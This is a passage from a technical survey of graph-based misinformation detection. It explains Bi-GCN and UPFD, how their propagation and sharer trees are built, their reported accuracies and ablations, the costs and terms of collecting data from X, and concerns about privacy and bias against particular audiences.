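| Reply tree, as in Bi-GCN | a source post and the posts below it | one post answers or reposts the other | only for reposts |
| User-news graph | many users and many stories | the user shared the story | no |
| News-to-news graph | many stories | the same users shared both | no |

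Suppose users A, B and C share one story, and users B, C and D share another. The user-news graph has six links, three for each story. The news-to-news graph has one link between the two stories, with a weight of 2 because B and C shared both. Neither graph depends on the order of sharing, so a researcher can build both correctly even if that order is wrong or unknown.

The last two graphs avoid the guessing, but they depend on people sharing more than one story. If none of a new story's sharers appear elsewhere in the data, it has no link to any other story, directly or through a user. Both graphs also lose information that a tree keeps. For example, a user-news link looks the same whether someone was the first to share the story or the ten-thousandth.

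The UPFD graphs are strict trees, with one link fewer than nodes in each graph. The 314 Politifact graphs have 41,054 nodes and 40,740 links in total, and the 5,464 Gossipcop graphs have 314,262 nodes and 308,798 links. Every sharer therefore has exactly one parent, even a user who had seen the story from five different friends.

### Missing accounts

Some sharers are missing when researchers collect the data. Their accounts may be private, suspended or deleted. In the example, if A is missing, UPFD's first rule attaches B to S and the chain loses a step. Any missing account can therefore change the parents of the sharers who remain.

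UPFD needs each sharer's recent tweets as well as their place in the tree. When an account was no longer accessible, Dou and colleagues kept its node, because deleting it would break up the cascade, and filled it with randomly chosen tweets from other users who had shared the same story.

The substitution keeps the tree complete but adds no information about the missing user. On average, the borrowed tweets resemble those of the remaining sharers, so the audience looks more uniform than it was. This matters most if the missing accounts were unusual. Platforms suspend accounts for spam and manipulation, and such accounts were probably more common among the sharers of some fake stories than among those of real ones. If so, the substitution replaces some of the most informative histories with ordinary ones. Dou and colleagues do not report how many accounts they replaced, so the size of the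 effect is unclear.

The losses also grow with time. Under X's *Developer Policy*, anyone who stores posts must delete those that disappear from the platform, as soon as reasonably possible or within 24 hours of a request. Anyone sharing a collection must generally pass on only the post and user IDs, which the recipient uses to request the content again from X. The recipient won't get posts that have disappeared in the meantime, so two teams that start from the same list a year apart could build different trees.

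### Who can collect the records in 2026

The main Twitter benchmarks were built when researchers could collect tweets in bulk at little or no cost. X now charges by the item, a change that Duong (2026) dates to April 2026 in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. Before then, developers chose between flat plans at $200 and $5,000.

X charges $0.005 for each post read and $0.010 for each account returned in a follower or following list. Dou and colleagues collected nearly 20 million tweets, which would cost about $100,000 at these rates. X says its pay-per-use plan is capped at 3 million post reads a month, so the collection would take almost seven months unless the team moved to an enterprise plan. UPFD's first rule also requires a list of the accounts each sharer follows. At 200 tweets each, 20 million tweets would come from at least 100,000 accounts. If each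 followed only 100 others, complete lists would add $100,000.

The terms also limit what researchers may do with the data:

- Since June 2025, according to Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, developers may not use posts to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. A small graph classifier is probably not one, but a team that wanted to adapt a large language model to read the posts could run into the ban.
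- X's *Restricted use cases* forbids developers from inferring a user's political or religious beliefs, and lists individual profiling among its prohibited uses. UPFD describes people by their past posts precisely because their beliefs may explain what they share. It never names those beliefs, but X could object to it.
- Without X's written permission, researchers may not publish findings that identify content or behaviour that breaks its rules, according to X. That could cover work on networks of fake accounts.

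X's pages conflict on how many identification numbers academics may share. The redistribution policy allows only as many as X has approved in writing, while the page on restricted uses allows an unlimited number for non-commercial research.

Researchers who study risks in the European Union can also apply for platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X's developer agreement limits this access to non-commercial research that helps to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU. Researchers may not share the material, or anything derived from it, with people outside their approved application, except with regulators or where the law requires it.

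Disinformation could plausibly count as a systemic risk, so a team might well get access to build and test a detector this way. But it apparently could not publish its graphs the way Dou and colleagues did. That makes it harder for other teams to check results and gives researchers a reason to keep using the old benchmarks.

Bluesky is more open and has offered a public stream of every post. The researchers who rebuilt the cascades collected their Bluesky data from this stream in March 2024, but they still had to guess the parents.

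### Where new labels would come from

A new benchmark also needs verdicts on the stories, which access to posts doesn't provide. Existing labels came mostly from journalists and fact-checking sites, and platforms have become a less certain source of verdicts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US programme of outside fact-checkers and rely on notes written by users, as X does.

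User notes are a possible substitute, but a note adds context to one post, often without a verdict on the whole story. Users also have more reason to write a note about a misleading post than an accurate one, so a data set built from notes would probably be short of confirmed true stories, as GossipCop's ratings were.

Verdicts also arrive after the story has spread. If a team waits for them before collecting the cascade, some of the accounts and posts will already be gone. Collecting cascades as they happen reduces this loss, but it requires collecting data on many stories that no one will ever check.

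## Bi-GCN: reading the tree from the source down and from the replies up

Bi-GCN's trees include replies, so it depends less on guessed parents than a model built on reshares alone does. Bian and colleagues designed it to fill what they saw as gaps in two earlier models, the propagation tree kernel and the recursive neural network RvNN.

### The tree kernel and RvNN

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two objects are. Ma and colleagues wrote one for propagation trees in 2017 and passed its scores to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can work from similarities alone. For two posts $v_i$ and $v_j$ from different trees, the similarity is

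$$f(v_i, v_j) = e^{-t}\,\big(\alpha E + (1-\alpha) J\big)$$

where $t$ is the difference between the posts' delays after their source posts, $E$ compares the users who wrote them, $J$ is the Jaccard index of their words and word pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between users and words. The time factor is there because a sceptical question asked early may point to a false rumour, while the same question much later may only mean that nobody has settled the matter. The kernel matches each post with the most similar post in the other tree, then compares the replies to both, level by level. Two trees score high when similar posts drew similar answers.

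The method reached an accuracy of 0.750 on Twitter15 and 0.732 on Twitter16, against 0.548 and 0.585 for a classifier that used the words of each tree without its structure. But the method has to compare a new tree with every tree in the training set to label it. Bian and colleagues left it out of their Weibo experiments because this takes too much computation.

Ma, Gao and Wong (2018), in *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks*, removed the need for these comparisons. RvNN builds a vector for each post from the post's own words and the vectors of its neighbours in the tree. The bottom-up version starts at the leaves, the posts that nobody answered, and works towards the source. At post $j$ it computes

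$$h_j = (1 - z_j) \odot h_S + z_j \odot \tilde{h}_j$$

- $h_S$ is the sum of the vectors of the direct replies to $j$.
- $\tilde{h}_j$ is a candidate vector that the network computes from those replies and the words of $j$.
- $z_j$ is a gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the candidate to let in.
- $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number.

The vector that reaches the source represents the whole tree. The top-down version starts at the source and uses the parent's vector in place of $h_S$. It then takes the largest value in each position across the leaf vectors.

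The argument for using a tree is that a reply such as "exactly!" means little without the post it answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that people tend to agree with posts that deny a false rumour and to question posts that deny a true one. A model that only counts supportive words would count agreement with a denial as support for the story. The top-down version scored higher, with 0.723 on Twitter15 and 0.737 on Twitter16, against 0.708 and 0.718 for the bottom-up version.

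Bian and colleagues objected that RvNN follows chains of replies (which they call propagation) but neglects how widely a post spreads among the people who respond to it (dispersion). This criticism fits the top-down version better than the bottom-up one, which does add up all the replies to a post. They also objected that the top-down version takes its final vector from the leaves alone, so the latest posts dominate, and those often add little information. A plain GCN would capture breadth but not which post replied to which.

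### From words to a verdict

Bi-GCN runs two GCNs on the same tree and joins their results. Both start from the 5,000 word values per post described in the first section, which are weighted by a method called TF-IDF. But according to the README of *BiGCN*, a GitHub copy of the published code, the Weibo file contains word counts, so TF-IDF may only have been used to choose the words.

Bi-GCN's Twitter input is the word file made for RvNN, and Ma and colleagues had removed all retweets from their trees because a retweet adds no words. Bi-GCN's Twitter trees therefore probably contain only source posts and replies. The counts support this, since Bian and colleagues list an average of 223 posts per tree for Twitter15, but Cui and Jia (2025), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, count about 50 replies. If the trees contain no retweets, guessed parents are hardly an issue for the Twitter results.

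The links go into a table $A$ with a 1 in row $t$ and column $s$ when post $t$ answers post $s$. For the four-post example, where B and C answer A and D answers B, the table is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-down half of the model uses this table, so each post takes in its parent's values. The bottom-up half uses the transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped), so each post takes in its replies' values. Both halves add a link from each post to itself and rescale the result as in the ordinary GCN rule, which gives $\hat{A}^{TD}$ and $\hat{A}^{BU}$.

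Each half then has two layers. In the top-down half they are

$$H_1 = \sigma(\hat{A}^{TD} X W_0), \qquad \tilde{H}_1 = [\,H_1,\; X^{root}\,]$$

$$H_2 = \sigma(\hat{A}^{TD} \tilde{H}_1 W_1), \qquad \tilde{H}_2 = [\,H_2,\; H_1^{root}\,]$$

where $X$ is the table of word features, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are trained weights, and square brackets mean placing two tables side by side. $X^{root}$ repeats the source post's word features in every row, and $H_1^{root}$ does the same with the source's values after the first layer. Bian and colleagues call this root feature enhancement. It gives every post direct access to the source, however far down the tree it is.

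The bottom-up half has the same form with its own weights. The last steps average the rows of each half, join the two averages and pass the result through ordinary network layers and a softmax:

$$S = [\,\mathrm{mean}(\tilde{H}_2^{TD}),\; \mathrm{mean}(\tilde{H}_2^{BU})\,], \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{FC}(S))$$

With 64 hidden numbers per post, each half contributes 128 numbers to $S$, so the classifier receives 256. The graph layers alone have about 1.3 million weights, because each of the four weight tables turns 5,000 or more numbers into 64. Five-fold cross-validation on Twitter15 leaves about 1,190 labelled trees for training. A network this large could memorise them, so training includes several precautions.

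One of them is DropEdge, which removes a random 20% of the links in each pass over the training data. Bian and colleagues compare it to randomly rotating or flipping images when training an image classifier. The label stays the same while the tree changes a little each time, so the network can't rely on any single link. They also set half of the hidden values to zero at random (dropout), penalise large weights, and stop training once the loss on validation data has not fallen for ten passes.

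### The example in both directions

With plain averages in place of the GCN weights, and $W$ again set to 1, the two halves give these values for the example:

| Post | Start | With parent, round 1 | With parent, round 2 | With replies, round 1 | With replies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
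| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.71 |

In the top-down half, the source's value never changes because it has no parent, and each reply's value moves towards that of the post it answers. A reply's value therefore reflects both the reply and its context. D's value falls from 6 to 3 because it answers B, which started at 0. In the bottom-up half, posts that nobody answered keep their own values, and a post with replies takes on some of theirs. B's value rises from 0 to 3 in the first round because D's reaction now counts towards it.

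Moving D so that it replies directly to A raises one first-round mean from 3 to 3.5 and lowers the other from 3.25 to 2.75, and the classifier receives both. The undirected average gives only one number per tree, which rises from 2.83 to 3.25.

Unlike plain averages, the real GCN weights can let the number of direct replies reach the classifier, even though the readout is an average. In the bottom-up half, as Bian and colleagues define the rescaling, a source with $k$ unanswered replies receives each reply's values multiplied by $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. If every post has the value 1, the source ends the first round at about 3.1 with 10 replies and about 10 with 100. Root feature enhancement then copies the source's first-round values into every row, so the final averaging doesn't dilute them.

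### Accuracy on random splits

Bian and colleagues randomly split each data set into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Cui and Jia later reran Bi-GCN on ten random splits, along with an undirected version that also used the source post's features.

| Model | Weibo | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on hand-chosen features | 0.831 | 0.454 | 0.473 |
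| Propagation tree kernel | – | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| RvNN, top-down | 0.908 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Bi-GCN | 0.961 | 0.886 | 0.880 |
| Bi-GCN, rerun by Cui and Jia | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.880 |
| Undirected version, same rerun | 0.940 | 0.840 | 0.875 |

Bi-GCN beats RvNN by 5 points on Weibo, 16 on Twitter15 and 14 on Twitter16. In the rerun, its lead on Twitter15 fell by 4 points to 12.

The Bi-GCN paper's scores for the older models are less reliable than they look. Bian and colleagues describe new implementations and a common five-way split, but their Twitter scores for the tree kernel and RvNN are probably copied from the original papers, because they match to the third decimal for accuracy and for each of the four classes. The kernel's original scores came from a three-way split of 90% of the data, so it trained on about 60% of the trees, while Bi-GCN trained on 80%. When Ma and colleagues reran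 the kernel for their RvNN paper, on trees without retweets, its accuracy was only 0.667 and 0.662 on the two Twitter datasets.

One of the Weibo rows can't be right. It lists an accuracy of 0.885 for a support vector machine on time-series features, but the same row has the model correctly identifying 93.2% of the false stories and only 4.7% of the true ones. About half the stories in the data set are true, so those rates give an accuracy of about 49%.

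The main result holds despite this, because the gap between Bi-GCN and the other models is large. But this also means that a difference of two or three points between figures from separate papers is very weak evidence that one model is better.

The paper also doesn't say which trees were used as validation data to decide when to stop training. If they were the test trees, the reported accuracy would be somewhat too high. A random split can also put posts about the same event in both training and test data, which makes the test easier than classifying posts about a new event.

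### Which parts of the model matter

An ablation removes one part of a model at a time to see how much it contributes. Bian and colleagues compared eight variants: top-down only, bottom-up only, undirected and two-way, each with and without the source post's features. Three results stand out:

- Adding the source's features improved every variant.
- Neither direction alone consistently beat the undirected network.
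- The two-way model beat all the others on all three data sets.

Even the weakest of the eight beat every older model in the comparison by a wide margin. Most of the gain over RvNN therefore came from using a GCN on these word features, and the second direction added less.

Cui and Jia's rerun suggests that this amount is very small. The two-way model beat the undirected one by 0.2 points on Weibo, 0.4 on Twitter15 and 0.5 on Twitter16, but they report a spread of 0.5 to 0.9 points for each figure. The difference went the same way on a fourth data set, DRWeibo, so there may be a real gain. The two-way model also has twice as many weights in its graph layers as any of the others, so some of that gain could come from its size.

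Part of the reason is that the trees are wide and shallow. Cui and Jia found that 65% of replies in the Weibo benchmark trees, 71% in Twitter15 and 64% in Twitter16 answer the source directly. Only about a tenth of these drew any reply of their own. For most posts, then, the top-down half adds only the source and the bottom-up half adds nothing. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) had made the same point about RvNN, whose design assumes that signals travel up and down long conversations.

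Cui and Jia then deleted a growing share of the unanswered direct replies and classified the remaining trees with Bi-GCN. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly. These replies make up most of each tree, so most of the breadth that the bottom-up half was meant to capture seems to carry little information about whether a story is true.

The tree's shallowness also explains why the undirected network gains little from receiving information in both directions. Cui and Jia (2026), in *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, attribute this small gain to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all the nodes alike. All direct replies are two links apart, through the source, so two undirected layers mix each one with all the others.

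In the four-post example, the starting values range from 0 to 6. After two rounds, that range shrinks to 0.67 with undirected links, 1.5 in the top-down half and 4 in the bottom-up half. Directed links prevent the mixing because a reply takes in either its parent or its own replies, but never its siblings.

### Words and shape

Bi-GCN takes the words of each post as input, and some of its output doesn't depend on the tree. In the top-down half, the source has no parent, so its first-layer values depend only on its own words. Root feature enhancement copies those 64 numbers into every post's row, and averaging the identical rows returns them unchanged. A quarter of the 256 numbers that reach the classifier therefore depend only on the source post's text. Training could produce a good text classifier from those and ignore the rest, so Bi-GCN's accuracy alone doesn't show that the way a story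 spreads reveals whether it is false, although it is often taken as evidence of this.

Bian and colleagues did not test a version without words. The closest evidence comes from other models. *Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (2020) reports two-class accuracy for several versions of one detector:

| Input | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Final tree, no words | 0.557 | 0.561 |
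| Growth of the tree over time, no words | 0.855 | 0.754 |
| Words and growth of the tree | 0.943 | 0.836 |

The finished tree on its own did little better than chance, about the same as the 57% that a single cut-off on cascade size or depth would give on the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues. The order in which the tree grew was far more useful, but Bi-GCN does not receive it because its table of links contains no times.

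On the harder four-class task, text alone gives most of the accuracy, though the propagation graph adds some. *Rumor Detection with Self-supervised Learning on Texts and Social Graph* (2022) reports that a version using only the rumour's text reached an accuracy of 0.803 on Twitter data, where guessing would give about 0.25. A version with a two-layer GCN on the propagation graph reached 0.880.

The tree kernel provides the best evidence that structure helps. Without any user information, it scored 0.697 on Twitter15, while the same kind of classifier with a plain bag of words scored 0.548. Both used the text of the whole tree, so the 15-point gain comes from knowing where and when each post appeared. This fits the argument behind RvNN that the tree matters because it shows what each reply is responding to. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a story's path alone would reveal whether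 it is fake. A detector that depends on what people write in reply would also fail on a cascade of reposts without comments.

### Later models

Many later detectors keep Bi-GCN's two directions, its use of the source post, or both, and change another step. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* replaces DropEdge's uniform removal with one that is more likely to keep posts that started long discussions and always keeps the source. Its model, RAGCL, makes two altered copies of each tree by deleting posts, links or features, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. RAGCL scored 0.962 on Weibo, 0.867 on Twitter15 and 0.905 on Twitter16, about 2 points above the paper's rerun of Bi-GCN on each. Both models were run in the same set-up, so this comparison is better evidence of progress than most.

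In *Early Rumour Detection with Temporal Bidirectional Graph Convolutional Networks*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduce tBi-GCN, which weights each link by the delay between the two posts, so a reply after a minute counts differently from a reply after a week. This addresses the gap that the no-words experiment exposed. But on five PHEME events they describe the model's early-detection performance only as "comparable" to that of other leading models, so adding delays did not by itself bring a clear advance.

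Two models from 2026 add or substitute a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in which every item can draw directly on every other:

- TRGCN, by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRGCN*, places a transformer between two GCN layers and gives each post a code for its depth in the tree. It still starts from the same 5,000-word vocabulary size. It scored 0.894 on Twitter15 and 0.901 on Twitter16, but Bi-GCN is not among the models it was up against. Its lead over Bi-GCN's published scores is 0.8 and 2.1 points, less than the 4 points that Bi-GCN itself lost on Twitter15 in a rerun.
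- P2T3, from Cui and Jia's 2026 paper, drops the graph network. It cuts each tree into conversations that run from a direct reply down to a leaf, and marks every post with its conversation and depth. It first trains on more than 200,000 unlabelled trees from the same platform, learning to match source posts with their replies, and only then on the labelled ones. Cui and Jia report that it beat Bi-GCN on all four of their data sets.

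Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the word features with vectors from BERT, a pre-trained language model, and accuracy on Twitter15 fell from 0.894 to 0.333. They probably combined BERT with Bi-GCN incorrectly, since GACL, another detector that uses BERT features, scored 0.846 on the same data in Cui and Jia's experiments. Bi-GCN scored 0.844 in those experiments, so word features do not seem to limit these models.

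Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, give a large language model the text of every path from the source to a reply and ask how likely the source is to be a rumour. They then add a node representing "is a rumour" to the tree and link it to the replies whose paths scored above a threshold, or to the top 20% if too few did. A two-way graph attention network, which still appends the source's features, predicts whether the source should also be linked to this node.

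In one example, a true report about the Germanwings crash, the language model's estimate fell as each reply was added to the path. The model processes the replies in order, so it can use the context that RvNN and Bi-GCN tried to capture with word lists and averaging. It also uses information about the event from its training data, and because the PHEME events date from 2014 and 2015, that data may have included how some of those stories ended and influenced its estimates.

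Bi-GCN remains a standard point of comparison. *RumorGuard* (2026), from November, still includes both it and RvNN among its baselines.

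## UPFD: describing sharers by their past posts

Bi-GCN gets its evidence from what people write under a post, so a retweet without a comment adds almost nothing. UPFD (User Preference-aware Fake News Detection) instead uses the past posts of the person who retweeted. The model is based on confirmation bias, which depends on what people believe. Nobody can observe beliefs directly, so Dou and colleagues use an account's earlier tweets as a proxy. They call this the user's endogenous preference, and they call the cascade around the user the exogenous context.

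UPFD learns which kinds of posting history, averaged over all of a story's sharers, tend to go with false stories. It does not label individual users as spreaders of fake news. Because a history is text, UPFD can also describe an account that appears in none of the training stories, as long as the account has posted something.

### From 200 tweets to a verdict

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect the 200 most recent tweets of every account that shared the story.
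2. Turn each account's tweets into one list of numbers. Word2vec gives every word a fixed list of 300 numbers, similar for words that occur in similar contexts, and UPFD averages these over all the words in the 200 tweets. The alternative, BERT, takes the surrounding words into account and produces 768 numbers per tweet, which UPFD averages over the tweets. The article's text goes through the same encoder.
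3. Build the sharer tree with the two rules described earlier, with the article at the root and each account's numbers at its own node.
4. Run a GNN over the tree and average the resulting node values.
5. Place the article's text encoding beside that average and pass both to a small classifier.

With $h_v$ for the values of node $v$ after the GNN, $n$ for the number of nodes and $x_{news}$ for the encoded article, the last two steps are

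$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} h_v, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FC}([\,s,\; x_{news}\,])\big)$$

The fourth step can use any GNN. The paper's accompanying code, safe-graph's *GNN-based Fake News Detection* (2021), includes versions with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

Both encodings lose a lot of information. Someone who tweets half about football and half about vaccines gets a single vector somewhere between the two subjects, and so does someone whose individual tweets cover both.

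The dates of the tweets are a bigger worry. The Gossipcop stories date from 2018 or earlier, and Dou and colleagues released their data in 2021. An account that tweets once a day posts 200 tweets in less than seven months. If the team collected the tweets shortly before the release, many histories were written after the users shared the story, and some may reflect what later happened to the story. A detector on a live platform would have only the tweets posted before the share.

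### The reported accuracy

Dou and colleagues trained on 20% of the stories in each data set, tuned on 10% and tested on 70%. That left about 63 Politifact stories for training, which makes the test harder than Bi-GCN's, where 80% of the trees were training data.

| Model | Politifact | Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on the article's text alone | 71.04% | 85.76% |
| Best baseline, an earlier graph network by Monti and colleagues | 83.16% | 96.38% |
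| UPFD | 84.62% | 97.23% |

Compared with text alone, UPFD cut errors almost in half on Politifact and by about four fifths on Gossipcop. Its lead over the best baseline is much smaller, at 1.5 points on Politifact (about three of 220 test stories) and 0.9 points on Gossipcop (about 33 of 3,825). Because the Politifact test set is so small, each score on it has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Comparing two models on the same stories is less noisy, but the Politifact result is still weak evidence that histories beat the baseline's user features.

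Dou and colleagues also compared the tweet histories with profile features, ten attributes taken from each sharer's Twitter account. The histories did consistently better, whether encoded with word2vec or BERT.

Profiles can still be very useful when researchers extract more information from them. *The Role of User Profiles for Fake News Detection* (Shu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by UPFD team member Kai Shu, combined public facts about each account with traits inferred from it, including age, personality, location and political leaning. The researchers averaged these features over a story's sharers and gave the result to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. With no text and no propagation graph, it reached 90.9% accuracy on Politifact and 96.6% on Gossipcop, compared with 83.0% and 75.1% for the best text features in the same experiment. They trained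 on 80% of a larger set of stories, so the figures are not directly comparable with UPFD's, but a plain average over the sharers was clearly enough for high accuracy.

### How much the tree adds

The UPFD paper tests this by deleting every edge and keeping the nodes. The experiment uses word2vec and the graph layers of Monti and colleagues' model, and it leaves out the article text, so its scores don't match the main results.

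| Version, without the article's text | Politifact | Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|
| Histories and tree | 85.61% | 95.47% |
| Histories only, all edges removed | 81.63% | 93.92% |

The paper's text gives both pairs of figures as Politifact results, but the second pair must be for Gossipcop, since UPFD scores only about 85% on Politifact.

Removing the edges lowered the score by 4.0 points on Politifact and 1.6 on Gossipcop. Random guessing would score 50%, so the histories alone account for about 89% of the gain over chance on Politifact and 97% on Gossipcop. Because the edges are guesses, even the small gain from them may not come from the story's real path.

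The edges matter so little because most sharers in these trees link directly to the article. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, found that the share who do averaged 0.77 on Gossipcop and 0.61 on Politifact. In a typical Gossipcop graph of 58 nodes, that is about 44 of the 57 sharers.

In a perfect star, message passing has almost nothing to work with. Let $r$ be the article's value and $m$ the average value of its $k$ sharers. After one round of plain averaging, each sharer holds the mean of its own value and $r$, and the article holds the mean of everything. The readout is then

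$$\frac{1}{k+1}\left(k\,\frac{m+r}{2} + \frac{r+km}{k+1}\right)$$

For 57 sharers this comes to $0.51m + 0.49r$. A classifier that received $m$ and $r$ separately could compute the same number without any links.

Karn and Jensen then trained five GNNs on the UPFD graphs, along with a network that averages the node features and ignores the edges. The table gives accuracy over ten-fold cross-validation, with 95% confidence intervals.

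| Model | Gossipcop | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | 90.8 ± 3.0 | 74.3 ± 7.4 |
| GCN | 91.2 ± 1.7 | 70.5 ± 10.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7 ± 1.8 | 76.3 ± 8.6 |
| GAT | 91.5 ± 3.9 | 82.1 ± 4.3 |
| GNNCL (Han and colleagues' model) | 91.2 ± 6.3 | 80.7 ± 7.8 |
| GCNFN (Monti and colleagues' model) | 96.1 ± 1.6 | 82.7 ± 5.5 |

On Gossipcop, four of the five GNNs are within a point of the network without edges. GCNFN is well ahead, but it also receives the article's text separately, so part of its lead may not come from the tree. On Politifact, the intervals are too wide to rank most of the models. The paper is also inconsistent, since its text gives the network without edges 93.87% and 80.93%, which would put it closer to GCNFN.

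Karn and Jensen also rewired the edges at random, and accuracy on Gossipcop stayed above 90%. When they shuffled the node features among all the graphs, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance, while GCN and GNNCL kept about 80% accuracy. They suspect that GCN and GNNCL were using the size or density of the graphs, which differs between fake and real stories in these data.

This makes sense for GCN because its weights, as in Bi-GCN, make even an averaged readout depend on cascade size. If every node starts at 1, one GCN round on a star-shaped cascade gives an average of 0.85 with 10 sharers and 0.63 with 100. An accuracy of 80% from size alone would be far above the 57% that a cut-off on cascade size gives on the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues. The size difference in Gossipcop therefore probably comes partly from how its compilers collected the stories.

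Karn and Jensen attribute the strength of the node features to the emotional style of celebrity news. But according to PyTorch Geometric, every node except the root holds an encoding of a user's past tweets, so the features mostly separate audiences, as UPFD was designed to do. GNNs beat the edge-free network on artificial graphs whose features were noise and whose shapes differed by class, so the result on these benchmarks doesn't show that GNNs can't use structure.

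### Communities instead of histories

*Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (Chandra, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) describes users by the stories they share and the accounts they follow, rather than by their past tweets. Its detector, SAFER, builds a graph that links users to the stories they share and to the users they follow. A GNN trained to classify the articles in this graph learns a vector for each user. For a new article, SAFER averages its sharers' vectors and passes the result to a logistic regression, along with an encoding of the text from the language model RoBERTa.

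Chandra and colleagues compared SAFER with a much cruder rule that labels an article fake if its sharers have, on average, shared more fake articles than real ones. They tested both on GossipCop and on HealthStory, a set of 1,611 health news reports. The scores are F1, which combines the share of fake articles that the detector identifies with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. The graph rows use R-GCN, a GCN with separate weights for each kind of link.

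| Evidence | GossipCop | HealthStory |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone (RoBERTa) | 68.55 | 57.54 |
| Majority of sharers' past choices | 77.19 | 8.20 |
| Community graph, no article text | 89.68 | 46.28 |
| Community graph and text | 94.69 | 61.71 |

Judging an article by its sharers works well for celebrity gossip and hardly at all for health news, because the audiences differ. Among the active users in the GossipCop graph, 38% had shared only fake articles. In HealthStory, only about 10% had, while 74% had shared both real and fake articles, so knowing who shared an article is little help in judging whether it is true.

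Even on GossipCop, much of the signal comes from a few very busy accounts. Chandra and colleagues removed users who had shared more than 10% of the articles in a class, then lowered the limit to 5% and 1%. The F1 score of the R-GCN version fell from 94.69 to 81.87, then 77.16, then 65.89, which is below the score for text alone. With about 4,700 fake articles in the data, the 1% limit is about 47 articles, far more than most people share. Some of these accounts may be fan pages or automated feeds. Removing them also makes the graph sparser, which by itself hurts a GNN, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

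### Judging a story by its audience

A detector of this kind uses sharers' past posts to judge a claim that someone else made. One objection is that it needs data about each sharer. Another is that it may misclassify a true story if the people sharing it have posting histories like those of people who spread fake news.

#### Privacy

UPFD needs the last 200 tweets of everyone who shared a story, even people who shared only one accurate story. Twitter's rules stopped Dou and colleagues from publishing the tweets, but safe-graph released files that give each node's Twitter user ID and tweet time. Anyone who downloads them can see which accounts shared the stories labelled fake.

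Public tweets can reveal much more than their authors intended, even if an average of 200 encodings is no longer readable. Shu and colleagues inferred age, personality, location and political leaning with existing tools, and did not check how accurate the inferences were. A wrong guess about someone's politics would still affect how the news they share is classified.

SAFER avoids most of this by design. Chandra and colleagues use no profile information such as location, race or gender, and argue that their model therefore does not learn to associate population groups with particular behaviour. This argument is only partly convincing, because people follow and share along political and social lines, so a vector learned from those links can encode group membership even without profile data.

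#### True stories with distrusted sharers

Shu and colleagues found that the users most likely to share fake news were more politically biased and more often right-leaning than those most likely to share real news, who tended to be neutral. Political bias was the third most important feature in their classifier, after account age and verification. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat a right-leaning audience as evidence that a story is fake.

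Suppose, for example, that groups A and B each share 100 stories, and that 60 of A's and 10 of B's are false. A detector that uses only the audience classifies the most stories correctly by flagging everything from A and nothing from B. It gets 150 of the 200 right, or 75%, but it flags all 40 of A's true stories and misses all 10 of B's false ones.

UPFD also uses the article's text, which can correct the audience evidence but doesn't remove its influence. Suppose an article's wording is three times as common in false stories as in true ones. Combining this with each group's record gives the same article an 82% probability of being false if group A shares it and 25% if group B does.

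One argument for the method is that the records contain real information. If one audience does share more false stories, a detector that ignores this will make more mistakes overall. Platforms could also use the score only to decide which stories human fact-checkers look at first, so that nobody loses reach because of their readers. But Group A would still get more scrutiny, so fact-checkers would find more errors there, and those errors would then enter the next training set.

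It is unclear how often true stories are misclassified because of who shares them, since overall accuracy pools the stories of all audiences. Comparing error rates on true stories between audiences with different politics would be a more useful test. For publishers, *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that its misinformation models discriminated against one political group and performed worse on publishers with more extreme views. The accurate articles that Resnik and co-authors found circulating among sharers of fake news would be at similar risk.

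The labels may not be neutral between audiences. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) used crowds' judgements instead of fact-checkers' to estimate who shares fake news, and found signs of "fundamentally different understandings" of the term across party lines. A detector trained on fact-checkers' verdicts reproduces their side of such disagreements. That is defensible when the claim can be checked, but it won't persuade the people whose sharing makes the detector more likely to label a story fake.

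### Later models

Many later models keep UPFD's graphs or its main idea. *Modelling Social Context for Fake News Detection* (Saikia, Gundale and colleagues, 2022) combined a GNN over the propagation graph with a language model's encoding of the article. It described each node by simple features such as follower count, sentiment and the delay after the previous post. It left out follow links because Twitter's limits on data requests would make them hard to get at prediction time. The model reached F1 scores of 0.91 on Politifact and 0.93 on Gossipcop, using larger and less balanced versions of the data.

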